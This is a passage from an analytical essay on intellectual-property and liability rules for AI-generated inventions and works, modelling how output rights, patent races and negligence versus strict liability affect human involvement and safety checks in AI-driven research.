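De Rassenfosse and colleagues find a stronger case for output rights in the costs that follow invention. They assume that inventing costs nothing and ask who would pay to develop, test and manufacture something that every competitor may copy.

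Supporters of output rights draw their main evidence from government-funded research in the United States. Before 1980 the federal government usually kept the patents on inventions it had funded and licensed them only non-exclusively, so a company that developed one had no protection from rivals. Federal agencies had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of the 28,000 patents they held, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for patents that the government had let companies keep. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities and public research bodies to patent such inventions and license them exclusively, and university patenting and licensing revenue rose.

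The comparison probably overstates what exclusivity achieved. Companies had the most reason to seek ownership of inventions they already planned to use. Universities earned more from licensing, but that doesn't prove that more inventions reached the public. The analogy still fits the drug company's molecule fairly well, because somebody has to pay for the trials. The argument fails for an invention that is ready to use as soon as it exists. Competing firms would adopt it at once, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues acknowledge, and customers would get the whole benefit.

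Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a newer version of the argument in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). They expect the cost of generating scientific ideas to approach zero while physical experiments stay expensive. The problem is worst in drug development, where they cite estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug doubles about every nine years and that bringing one new drug to market costs around $2.6 billion. They warn that without legal protection, firms may decline to pay for experiments to validate ideas or may keep their results secret.

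One proposal is a market in which ideas earn money once experiments confirm them. An AI system would register an idea with a tamper-proof timestamp, and other AI systems would bet on its merits. A laboratory would license and test it. If the test succeeded, the originator would automatically receive a royalty. Some companies could then specialise in ideas and others in robotic experiments. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also expect invention and development to become more separate.

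Such a split could weaken safety oversight. A chemist at the company that designed a molecule can investigate how the AI system arrived at it, while an outside laboratory might receive only the finished design and a deadline. But the laboratory would be less attached to the design and might refuse it more readily.

Tomašev and colleagues devote a section to security risks, including biological misuse and AI that improves itself. They also warn that research records written for machines could make human oversight harder, especially in sensitive fields. De Rassenfosse and colleagues discuss safety only in terms of the cost of testing drugs and medical devices on people. Those tests show whether a medicine harms patients, but they come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory that made it.

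Testing can be funded without a patent on the invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues imagine a future in which everyone knows every useful compound and nobody can meaningfully invent one. Governments could then auction the exclusive right to develop each compound, as they auction radio frequencies. Abbott expects that in the long run drug companies may rely on exclusive rights that come with regulatory approval. Under either scheme, a company would no longer need a chemist to obtain the right. But it would earn its reward by developing and testing the product, and would have less reason to rush to patent an invention.

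### Whether refusing patents leads to secrecy

A company can keep an invention as a *trade secret* instead of applying for a patent. The law protects the secret if it is valuable and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This protection has no fixed end, but it doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently or by taking the product apart. Abbott warns that companies unable to patent AI inventions will keep them secret, as do de Rassenfosse and colleagues.

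The effect of a strict human-input requirement for patents would depend on the product. Secrecy offers little protection for a medicine, because rivals can buy the pill and analyse it, but it works better for a manufacturing process that never leaves the factory. The requirement would therefore push some processes into secrecy, while an unpatentable medicine might go undeveloped.

Secrets are also harder to sell. The owner has to find a buyer without advertising the secret, and a buyer who learns it may no longer need to pay. A study by Hegde and Luo, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite, found that once the United States began publishing patent applications 18 months after filing, companies reached licensing deals sooner.

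A company can also apply for the patent and leave out what the AI system did. King expects some organisations to credit employees with broad contributions to inventions that machines largely made. De Rassenfosse and colleagues want applicants to disclose how far AI was involved, so that researchers can measure it. Under the present rule, a company that discloses this honestly may lose its patent. An output right would remove that reason to lie, and might give regulators their first reliable measure of how much inventing happens without people. This is probably the best safety argument for the right, though none of its advocates presents it as one.

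Publication itself would help less. A patent doesn't record who supervised the AI system, what errors it made or how close it came to an accident. For a hazardous invention, such as a process that could also yield a poison, publishing the method might increase the danger.

An output right would also do little to open up the AI systems. Dornis's "withdrawal into darkness" refers to the technology used to invent, rather than the inventions themselves. A company with data that nobody else has doesn't fear imitation, so it can keep its AI system secret and avoid the disclosure that a patent requires. It could do the same while patenting everything the system produced.

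Dornis also worries that AI will produce many more inventions that work for reasons nobody understands. His example is aspirin, which manufacturers were selling in the nineteenth century but whose effect on the body scientists didn't explain until more than seventy years after the 1898 patent. This could matter for safety, because people who don't know why something works may not foresee how it will fail. But Dornis presents the problem as a loss of scientific understanding, and says his main concern isn't whether AI acts illegally or unethically. A patent wouldn't fix the problem, because the applicant has to explain how to make and use the invention, not why it works.

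### Copyright only for works that need people

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, concludes that raw AI output should be free for anyone to use, and puts the burden of proof on those who want a copyright in it. Elmahjub questions whose effort the right would encourage, since the person writing the prompt may contribute very little, developers may already earn enough in other ways, and the AI system needs no encouragement.

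A person who edits or arranges the output would still get copyright in those changes. Some people argue that no one would polish AI drafts without full copyright, but Elmahjub answers that customers and professional standards already give people reason to do so. Elmahjub's position leaves companies some reason to keep an editor, since they can own only the editor's contribution. Elmahjub focuses on access to culture and doesn't discuss whether an editor would make anything safer.

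In *Human-Required Originality* (2026), Whalen proposes changing the test for copyright so that a work qualifies only if the best AI models of the time could not have generated it with trivial human input, regardless of who or what made it. Courts would presume that a work qualified, and someone accused of copying could defeat the claim by showing that a model could easily have produced it. Whalen argues that copyright exists to encourage works that would not otherwise be created, and that a work anyone can generate for almost nothing doesn't need that incentive.

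Whalen also fears that people will stop creating routine content, which would deprive future models of good new material to learn from. The proposed test might make this worse in the short run. Suppose an agency needs stock pictures of people shaking hands. American law now protects a photograph but not a generated equivalent, which gives the agency some reason to hire a photographer. Under Whalen's test, the agency would hold copyright in neither, so it would choose the cheaper one. A novelist whose book no model could match would keep full protection and face fewer protected rivals. As models improved, more kinds of work would lose protection.

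The test would be hard to apply, for much the same reasons Dornis gives about obviousness. A court would have to decide what a model could have produced on some past date, and the developer might have withdrawn the model since then.

The proposal might affect safety most in software. A programmer who writes a routine function by hand could lose copyright in it because a model could have written the same thing. The employer would then have one less reason to pay for human programming, and might lose someone who notices security flaws. Whalen's summary of the proposal mentions the future of culture, innovation and AI training, but not safety.

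### Who should own the right

Supporters of output rights still have to say who would hold them. In *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?*, Gabison compares four candidates and finds that giving the right to any one of them would discourage someone else whose cooperation is necessary for the invention.

| Holder of the right | Argument in favour | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
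| Developer of the AI system | Nothing would exist without the system | Few people would buy or use a system whose inventions belonged to its maker |
| Owner of the AI system | The owner already has to bargain with both developer and user | The user has less reason to make an effort |
| User | The user sets the work in motion and has the strongest claim under current US patent law | Inventing is so cheap that users would produce and protect more than is good for society |
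| The AI system itself | It did the inventing | Nobody would run a system that kept its inventions |

Two American cases show how a court might treat a developer's claim to its AI system's output. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer couldn't grow new crops from patented soybeans without permission, because planting and harvesting them made new copies of the patented invention. A developer might similarly argue that it should control what its system produces. But in *Quanta v. LG* (2008), the court held that an authorised sale ends the patent owner's control over the product sold. Gabison thinks the *Quanta* rule fits AI better. Under that rule, a developer that wants a share of later inventions would have to negotiate for it in a licence.

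Abbott would give output rights to the system's owner by default and let the parties agree on something else. Gabison agrees that this would need the fewest extra negotiations, but he would rather let AI inventions and works fall into the public domain, because courts would avoid disputes over who contributed what and companies could still profit through secrecy, licensing and charging customers different prices. His fallback is a new right with a shorter term and higher fees, which Abbott would reject because it treats human and artificial inventors differently.

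Many users now rent access to a general-purpose model, as Citrini did with the Claude model that designed its proteins. Under Abbott's default, the rights would go to the model's owner, Anthropic, unless the contract gave them to Citrini. Standard terms of service could settle this for millions of customers without individual negotiation, so Gabison's concern about the cost of negotiating seems less serious now. However, a few large developers would write those terms and could ask for a share of their customers' discoveries.

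Who owns the output would also affect which safety decisions the reward influences. A right for users would most directly affect staffing, because users decide whether a chemist reads the system's proposals before they reach the laboratory. A right for developers would most directly affect the system's design, because developers decide whether it stops to ask for approval and which dangerous requests it refuses.

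Gabison doesn't discuss AI safety, but his objection to user ownership also applies to it. He argues that users will keep inventing as long as they profit, and will ignore the harm to others, such as later inventors whose work a patent blocks. Users may also not bear the harm from accidents, and the risk of an accident would probably rise with the amount of unsupervised work they had AI do.

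## Models of how output rights change the human share of work

Whether a firm keeps a person on the work depends partly on what that person costs and what the resulting right is worth. The first model is a simple illustration, and its figures are assumed unless sourced.

### One firm and one output

Suppose a firm's AI system has produced a molecule or a picture, and the firm must decide whether to pay someone to contribute enough for the output to qualify for a patent or copyright. The output is worth V to the firm with that right and U without it. The human contribution costs C and is assumed only to satisfy the law, without improving the output or preventing an accident.

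Under the human-input requirement the firm can pay for the contribution and earn V − C, or go without the right and earn U. It picks whichever is larger. If a legislature then creates an output right, the firm pays nobody and earns V. Its gain from the reform is therefore:

V − (the larger of V − C and U) = the smaller of C and V − U

If the human contribution costs less than the patent right adds (C < V − U), the firm was already paying for the contribution, and the reform saves it C. If the contribution costs more than that, the firm was going without the right, and the reform gives it V − U. The gain therefore never exceeds C, however valuable the patent is.

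Suppose the drug company's molecule is worth $50 million with a patent, after allowing for the chance that it fails in trials, and $5 million without one. The gap is large because, as Tomašev and colleagues argue, few firms would pay for trials of a compound that anyone could copy. A chemist who does enough to count as the inventor costs $100,000. The company therefore earns $49.9 million before the reform and $50 million after it, a gain of 0.2 per cent. Before the reform, the company would prefer to give up the patent only if the chemist cost more than $45 million.

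The company would still drop the chemist after the reform, since in this illustration the chemist does nothing else for it. But the output right would barely raise the return on autonomous drug discovery, so an investor deciding whether to fund it would hardly notice the difference.

Pay may also be the smallest part of C. If involving the chemist delays the application and creates a 2 per cent chance that a rival files first, the company loses another $1 million on average. A 5 per cent chance that a court later rejects the chemist's contribution costs it an average of $2.25 million. A drug company might therefore value an output right mainly as insurance against a lawsuit. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that copyright owners who sell worldwide face a similar uncertainty, since most countries' thresholds for human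 authorship are still unclear.

For other firms C will be close to zero. King lists people who may have contributed to an AI-enabled invention, including the scientists who set the objective, the users who gave instructions and the experimentalists who validated the result. A firm that already employs all of them can probably find one who qualifies.

### Cheap output in large volumes

For a stock image, even a small human contribution can cost more than the right is worth. *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an AI-assisted picture that the U.S. Copyright Office registered in January 2025, gives an idea of the minimum contribution required. Patry (2025) reports in *Cheese and AI* that Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, regenerated parts of the picture more than 35 times in about ten minutes. Invoke said it wanted to find the office's "floor". The office had refused to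 register the picture in August 2024, but reversed its decision after Invoke documented each edit. Patry thinks the changes were slight, and warns that few people will have Invoke's tools and lawyers.

At $30 an hour, ten minutes of editing costs $5. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* gives an example in which a contributor to its stock library earns $0.99 each time a customer licenses a picture. On the largest subscriptions, the payment can be as low as $0.33. Suppose a picture sells twice at the higher rate, making V about $2, and copying would halve this income, making U $1. The supplier would not spend $5 on editing to gain $1, so it leaves the picture unprotected and earns $1. An output right would double that. For a supplier with a million such pictures, the right is worth $1 million, while editing them all would cost $5 million.

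The human-input requirement is a trivial burden for the molecule, but it determines whether the stock image gets any right at all. Yet the reform does not reduce human work on the image, because nobody was editing it.

The right may also be worth less than $1 per picture. Adobe pays the same 33 per cent royalty on all photos and illustrations, including AI images, so U could be close to V. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) quotes a claim that Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in January and February 2025, though Adobe disputed the article's figure for AI's share of its library. Editing each image for ten minutes would have taken about 30,000 full-time workers. Contributors evidently supplied huge numbers of AI images while the Copyright Office was refusing to protect pictures made by prompting alone.

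An output right affects staffing most between these extremes, where C is a large part of the firm's earnings but still below V − U. Suppose an advertising picture is worth $300 with copyright and $100 without, and an illustrator charges $150 to rework the AI system's draft. Before the reform, the agency hires the illustrator and earns $150, whereas afterwards it earns $300 without hiring anyone.

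Drug companies could fall anywhere in this range too. A company might want patents on ten thousand variants of its molecule, mostly to keep rivals away. Each patent might be worth only a few thousand dollars, too little to justify paying a chemist to contribute to every variant, so the human-input requirement would limit how many the company could patent honestly.

The human share can also fall without anyone losing a job. If a picture costs $1.50 to generate and market, a supplier who can earn only $1 won't make it, but one who can earn $2 will. An output right would then add pictures that no person worked on. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026) measures a similar expansion at a large stock-image marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would allow labelled AI images, except in certain markets. Compared with the other markets, the number of images produced in the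 affected markets rose by an estimated 136 per cent, while the number made without generative AI fell by 15 per cent. For every 100 images that would otherwise have appeared, there were 236, of which 85 were made without generative AI. The non-AI share thus fell to 36 per cent, mostly because of the extra volume, although 29 per cent fewer artists were producing non-AI work. Because the change was to the marketplace's own rules and not to copyright law, the estimate can't show how large the effect of an output right would be.

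### Yang and Zhang's model of creators

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) models a whole market of creators and the AI company that serves them. In the December 2025 draft, the model runs for two periods. In each, every creator works without AI, works with it or produces nothing. Between the periods, the AI company can use creators' work to train a better AI model.

In this model, a good work is worth 1 to consumers and any other work is worth nothing. Creators' skill, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A creator working without AI makes a good work with probability x. With AI, the probability is λX + (1 − λ)x, where X is the quality of the AI model and λ is its weight in the result. Using AI therefore helps the least skilled creators most and can reduce the most skilled creators' chance of making a good work.

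Copyright lets a creator keep a share β of a good work's value. If the work came from AI, the creator keeps only φβ, where φ is the strength of protection for AI content as a fraction of full copyright. At φ = 1 the law treats both kinds of work alike. Even a country that grants no protection has a φ above zero, because creators can still earn something from unprotected work, for example by selling it directly to a publisher. The expected payoffs are:

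- Human work: βx − c_H
- AI work: φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − c_A − p
- Nothing: 0

Here c_H is the cost of working without AI, c_A is the creator's own cost when working with it, and p is the price of the AI service. Setting the payoffs from human and AI work equal gives the skill at which a creator is indifferent between them:

x* = (φβλX + c_H − c_A − p) / (β[1 − (1 − λ)φ])

Creators whose skill exceeds x* prefer to work without AI, and will do so if their skill also exceeds c_H/β, the level above which human work is profitable. Strengthening protection (raising φ) increases the numerator of x* and reduces its denominator, so x* rises at an increasing rate.

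Suppose β = 0.5, λ = 0.5, X = 0.6, c_H = 0.2, c_A = 0.05 and p = 0.05, and the price stays fixed. Human work is then profitable for anyone with skill above 0.4. At φ = 0.6, x* = 0.19/0.35 ≈ 0.543, so 45.7 per cent of creators work without AI.

| Protection for AI content (φ) | Work without AI | Work with AI | Produce nothing | Good human works per 100 creators | All good works per 100 creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
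| 0.2 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 42 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 45.7% | 47.6% | 6.7% | 35 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 26.7% | 73.3% | 0% | 23 | 59 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55 |

Strengthening the right has no effect below φ = 0.4, because anyone who could profit from AI work could earn more by hand. Just above that level, most of the people who take up AI are newcomers who would otherwise have produced nothing. At φ = 0.6, about 33 of every 100 creators are newcomers using AI, while 14 have given up human work.

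By φ = 1, the right leads some creators to use AI even though they are more likely to make a good work without it. A creator with skill 0.9 makes a good work 90 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with AI, but earns slightly more with AI (0.275 against 0.25) because using it costs less. The total number of good works therefore falls as φ approaches 1.

These percentages depend heavily on the price of AI. If AI were free, only 31 per cent of creators would work without it at φ = 0.6. In Yang and Zhang's own model, competition pushes the price to zero in the first period, when the company has no costs to cover, and in the second period the company charges just enough to pay for its training data.

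The example also sets the cost of AI at half that of human work, which seems far too high for pictures. If using AI cost 0.01 in total, nearly half of creators would use it even at φ = 0.2, which better fits the large influx of images at Adobe. Raising φ from 0.2 to 0.6 would then reduce the share of creators working without AI from 51 to 20 per cent. Cheap AI spreads even with little legal protection, and it makes creators respond more to the protection they get.

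Yang and Zhang assume in their model that courts and customers can tell AI content from human content. They defend this assumption by citing labelling laws in China and California and the possibility of heavy penalties for misrepresentation. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel are less confident in their chapter of *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by economists whom the U.S. Copyright Office convened. Where applicants can hide their use of AI, φ is already close to 1 and an output right would change little.

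### Fewer human works to train on

Stronger protection for AI output raises demand for AI tools, but Yang and Zhang find that it can leave the AI company short of material for its next model. They assume that only good human works improve a model. When plenty of older work remains unused, as they suggest is true for video, the company doesn't depend on what creators make now. Once that work runs out, the company needs new human work, but strong protection leads people to stop producing it.

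Yang and Zhang's numerical illustrations use a formula in which each further improvement takes more data than the last. Suppose there is no older work left, the company trains for free on everything good that people make, and training efficiency has the value they use most often. A model that starts at quality 0.6 then reaches 0.95 if φ was 0.2 in the first period, and 0.93 if φ was 0.6. If φ was 1, there was no new human work to train on, so the model stays at 0.6.

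If older data are scarce and an AI company can train on works without paying for them, a government that wants the best possible AI should give AI content the weakest protection. Abbott, by contrast, hopes that patents will speed up AI development. If the company has to pay for each work it trains on, stronger protection can improve the model. It makes creators willing to pay more for a good model, so the company can afford more data, and the payments persuade some people to keep working without AI. In Yang and Zhang's simulations of this case, model quality first rises and then falls as protection (φ) gets stronger.

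Whalen fears the same shortage of human work, but Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, find that AI models could deteriorate even if people kept contributing. In their model, creators rely more on AI as it improves, their work becomes more alike, and the next AI model learns less from it. They call this the "curse of precision". They study payment for training data rather than rights in the output, but a right that encouraged people to rely on AI would presumably make the problem worse.

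This matters more if AI developers need new human works. Yang and Zhang acknowledge leaving out user feedback, which can also improve a model. The argument applies better to pictures and prose than to drug discovery, where laboratory test results are useful training data regardless of whether a chemist or an AI system proposed the molecule.

### Human involvement within AI work

In Yang and Zhang's model, every AI user has the same λ and φ, so someone who accepts the first picture gets the same protection as someone who spends a week revising it. American law treats those two people differently, which matters a great deal to the result.

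The human-input requirement protects very little human work if a token contribution is enough to meet it. Suppose creators in the example could also edit an AI work just enough to earn full copyright, at an extra cost of 0.02. Then 92 per cent of creators would use AI and edit the result even at φ = 0.2, and only 8 per cent would work without AI, compared with 60 per cent when editing wasn't an option. Raising φ to 1 would save each editor 0.02, which is again the smaller of C and V − U. The reform would end the editing and lead the last 8 per cent to use AI, but most of the move away from human work would already have happened under the existing rule.

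The one-firm illustration has a similar gap because C buys either a sufficient contribution or nothing. A real company could keep a chemist for one hour or for the whole project, so an output right might shorten the chemist's involvement without ending it.

Neither model includes accidents or *safety effort*, so a fall in the human share doesn't directly imply a loss of safety. In Yang and Zhang's model, "human work" means work done without AI, so those creators aren't supervising an AI system. A person who checks every step of an AI system's work counts as an AI user, as does someone who types one request and leaves. The drug example assumes that the chemist is useful only for securing the patent. If the chemist also prevented accidents that would cost the company itself more than $100,000 on average, the company would keep the chemist after the reform.

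## Models of safety effort under competition and liability

A company that employs a chemist to prevent costly accidents may still let her go if her checks take a month and a rival could file for the same patent in that time. The amount of safety effort the company keeps up depends on what it gains by being first and how much of the resulting harm it must pay for.

### Why a larger prize buys speed

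*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) models a race between identical firms looking for the same invention. The first to finish wins a prize, and the others get nothing. Each firm decides at the start how much to spend. Spending more raises its chance of succeeding in any given month but doesn't guarantee that it finishes first.

A firm keeps spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. If the prize V rises, the same extra chance of winning is worth more, so every firm spends more and the invention arrives sooner. Loury also finds that each firm spends more than is best for society, even if nobody gets hurt, because it ignores the loss its success would inflict on its rivals.

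Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed Loury's model so that firms pay running costs until one of them wins, rather than a single sum at the start. This reverses one of Loury's results, so that each firm spends more, instead of less, as rivals join. But a larger prize still brings the invention sooner. Suppose two firms race, the chance of success rises with the square root of spending, and firms don't discount future income. A 10 per cent larger prize then raises each firm's rate of spending by 21 per cent and shortens the expected wait for the invention by 9 per cent.

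*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that past research gives a firm no advantage in either model, so no firm can pull ahead. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys other models in which experience counts. In these models, if luck plays little part, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader can carry on as if it had no rivals. A larger prize would probably speed up a close race more than a lopsided one.

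These models suit patents because the first company to file can stop a second from selling the same molecule, even if the second found it independently. Under copyright, two people who independently write similar songs can each hold the rights to their own version. A company making AI songs might hurry to catch a fashion, but it needn't fear that a rival will register the song first. An output right would therefore directly create a race to file first only if it were a patent or something similar.

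The patent filing date also affects which checks a company might rush. Drug companies usually file long before clinical trials finish, so the pressure to rush falls mainly on design and early laboratory work, where an AI system's mistake could endanger the people in the laboratory.

### When speed costs safety

Firms in Loury's model can speed up only by spending more money, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that can speed up by taking risks. They designed the model for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they say it can apply to other technology races.

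Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team also gives up ε of its chance of success if it was going to win anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

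s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Going from two teams to five thus raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

A patent would affect safety in this model through e, the gap in value between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose a team values winning at 60, a rival's success at 20 and a disaster at −40, so e = 40/100 = 0.4. If a patent adds 25 to the value of winning, e rises to 65/125 = 0.52. With five teams and μ = 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.38. But if the team itself would bear enough of the harm to value a disaster at −10,000, e would be close to zero with or without the patent, and the teams would choose complete safety. So a patent is most dangerous when most of the harm would fall on other people.

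A larger prize could also attract more teams. In Loury's model, firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

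Their most surprising result is that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability and 67 per cent if every team knows every capability. Publishing patent applications could therefore add to the danger, but probably not by much, because they typically appear 18 months after filing, and the race may have changed a lot by then.

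### An illustration with two developers

A simpler model, with assumed figures, puts the prize and the cost of liability into one formula. Two developers race for a patent. Each chooses a level of corner-cutting, a, from 0 (it does every check) to 1 (it does none). The first developer wins with probability a₁/(a₁ + a₂). The winner earns V − ka, where V is the prize and k is the harm it would have to pay for, on average, if it did no checks at all. The loser earns nothing. The first developer's expected profit is therefore:

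[a₁/(a₁ + a₂)] × (V − ka₁)

Cutting slightly more corners raises its chance of winning but also raises the bill if it wins. At its best choice, the two effects cancel:

a₂(V − ka₁)/(a₁ + a₂)² = ka₁/(a₁ + a₂)

The developers are identical, so both choose the same level, a. The left side becomes (V − ka)/(4a) and the right side becomes k/2, which gives:

a = V/(3k)

If V is more than 3k, both developers skip every check. Otherwise, corner-cutting depends only on the ratio of the prize to the liability.

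| Case | Prize, V | Liability, k | Corner-cutting, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 million | $50 million | 0.333 |
| Prize 0.2% larger | $50.1 million | $50 million | 0.334 |
| Prize 10% larger | $55 million | $50 million | 0.367 |
| Prize and liability both 10% larger | $55 million | $55 million | 0.333 |
| Liability halved | $50 million | $25 million | 0.667 |

A 10 per cent larger prize leads to 10 per cent more corner-cutting unless liability also rises by 10 per cent. The developers gain nothing from cutting corners, because each still wins half the time. Each expects to earn V/3, where V is the prize, but could expect almost V/2 if they agreed to do nearly all the checks.

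Courts could raise k along with the prize. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) cites an argument by Baumann and Heine that punitive damages could offset the competitive pressure to launch products too early. Punitive damages wouldn't restrain a start-up with few assets, because it can't pay more than it owns.

The 10 per cent result fails if customers pay for safety. Suppose a developer that did no checks would also lose sales worth the entire prize. Its cost of corner-cutting is then k + V instead of k, so a = V/[3(k + V)]. If k and V both start at $50 million, a 10 per cent larger prize raises corner-cutting by only about 5 per cent, from 0.167 to 0.175. The result also fails if safety checks don't delay development. If software can run them while design work continues, skipping them doesn't help a developer win.

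An output right may also be only a small part of V. The drug company in the earlier illustration gained 0.2 per cent from the reform, so it would cut corners only about 0.2 per cent more. AI laboratories also compete for customers and investors, whatever the law says about their systems' output. But the effect could be much larger for the thousands of minor variants of a molecule that don't justify a chemist's time. Without patents there is little reason to be first with any of them, so an output right could start a race that hardly existed.

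The formula also treats all shortcuts alike, but the human-input requirement imposes an unusually large penalty for skipping the chemist's contribution. A legal right to autonomous AI output would remove that penalty even if the prize stayed the same.

### Care per use and amount of use

Liability affects both how carefully a company does something and how often. The standard accident model in law and economics, which Steven Shavell helped develop, treats these as separate choices. It compares *negligence*, where a company pays for an accident only if it was careless, with *strict liability*, where it pays however careful it was.

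Suppose a company's AI system designs experiments for an automated laboratory, and an accident does $1 million of harm to people outside the company. Without a human check, one experiment in 4,000 causes an accident, so the average harm is $250 per experiment. A check that costs $100 per experiment reduces the accident rate to one in 20,000 and the average harm to $50. The check is worthwhile because it prevents an average of $200 of harm per experiment, twice what it costs.

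Under strict liability, each experiment costs the company $150 with the check and $250 without it, so the company does the check and runs only experiments worth more than $150. Under negligence, a court would consider it careless to skip the check, so the company also does it. But the company pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so each experiment costs it only $100, and it will run some that are worth less than the $150 they cost society. If it runs 1,500 experiments instead of 1,000, the expected harm rises from $50,000 to $75,000, even though each experiment is as safe as under strict liability.

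An output right would also lead the company to run more experiments, because each one would be worth more to it. This would cause more accidents even if the company still checked its experiments. Strict liability would at least make the company pay for the extra accidents.

### Abbott's proposal on negligence

Abbott, who wants patents for AI-generated inventions, has proposed a second legal reward for autonomy. American courts generally hold human drivers liable for injuries only if they were careless, but a self-driving car's manufacturer is generally strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that this difference discourages companies from replacing people with machines that would cause fewer accidents.

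Abbott would let a supplier avoid strict liability by proving that its system is probably safer, on average, than a reasonable person. The supplier would then pay only if a court found the system's action careless by human standards, regardless of how the supplier had designed it. Strict liability would return if the safety claim proved wrong. In Abbott's example, a carmaker predicts one death per 200 million miles, but injured people show that the real figure is one per 50 million.

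Abbott would eventually hold people to the standard of machines too. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car, and the driver can't stop in time. If an automated car would have stopped within 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have done better. In a laboratory, the same rule could make a company pay for a chemist's mistake that an AI system would have avoided. The company would then face a cost for keeping the chemist as well as a reward for removing them.

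Abbott supports the change with a numerical example. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and a computer is ten times safer. If a person and a computer each drive ten billion miles, they cause 110 deaths in total. Making the computer another ten times safer reduces the total to 101, whereas replacing the person with a second ordinary computer reduces it to 20. He concludes that once machines are safer than people, wider adoption can matter more than further improvement.

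The calculation holds the number of miles fixed. For cars this may not matter much, since people would have to drive five and a half times as far before deaths returned to 110. AI research could grow far more than that. Citrini's project ran more than 300 sub-agents in one night. If a system is ten times safer than a chemist per experiment but runs a hundred times as many experiments, it will cause ten times as many accidents and still count as safer under Abbott's test.

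An average can also hide rare disasters. Abbott accepts that a self-driving car might hit more white cars than a person would, as long as it had fewer collisions overall and those with white cars weren't disproportionately harmful. That last condition might fail in a biology laboratory, where an AI system could spill fewer chemicals than people do but be more likely to release something that spreads.

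Proving that a system is safer takes a lot of data. Abbott wrote that computers were already safer drivers than people, and compared the first known death in about 130 million miles of Tesla's Autopilot with a human rate of about one per 100 million. But a rate based on a single death is very uncertain, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval running from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Tesla also said the driver should have stayed alert, so the record was for a machine with a human supervisor and is even weaker evidence of how safe the system would have been alone.

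Abbott acknowledges that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to improve their products, and that his test would tempt them to exaggerate how safe their systems are. He thinks negligence claims would preserve enough of that incentive, and that regulators could set minimum standards if not. Ken Abraham and Cathy Sharkey argue in the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different liability rules.

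Negligence would work well if courts could see every precaution a company took. But Abbott wants them to look at what the machine did, and courts may learn little from a single action about how much testing the developer skipped. If developers paid for half as much of the harm from their corner-cutting, k would halve and corner-cutting would double. A 10 per cent larger prize would increase corner-cutting much less in the same model. Abbott's liability proposal could therefore matter more for safety than his patent proposal, at least where the machine's safety advantage is doubtful.

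### What liability did to medical devices

Manufacturers often complain that liability discourages innovation. If so, making AI developers pay for more harm might reduce corner-cutting only by also stopping useful work. In three studies of medical devices, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability's effect on innovation depends on who has to pay.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) examined how doctors' exposure to lawsuits affected medical-device patenting. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 American states introduced or removed caps on what patients could win for harms such as pain and suffering. The study compared patenting within each state before and after these changes, using the other states to account for national trends. Inventors filed about 14 per cent fewer medical-device patents while a cap was in force. The effect was strongest in fields where patients often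 sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, with no clear effect on non-medical measuring instruments.

Galasso and Luo think that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk to patients, and that a cap on damages weakens this demand. Similarly, a hospital or laboratory that has to pay for AI accidents could have more reason to buy monitoring tools, which would give developers more reason to invent them. Galasso and Luo counted patents rather than injuries, so their study doesn't show that patients were safer without the caps.

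Liability had the opposite effect when it reached suppliers. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market. Galasso and Luo's 2019 paper compared patents on other implants with patents on non-implant devices from 1985 to 1995. Implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. Implant patenting by US companies also fell substantially relative to that by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere.

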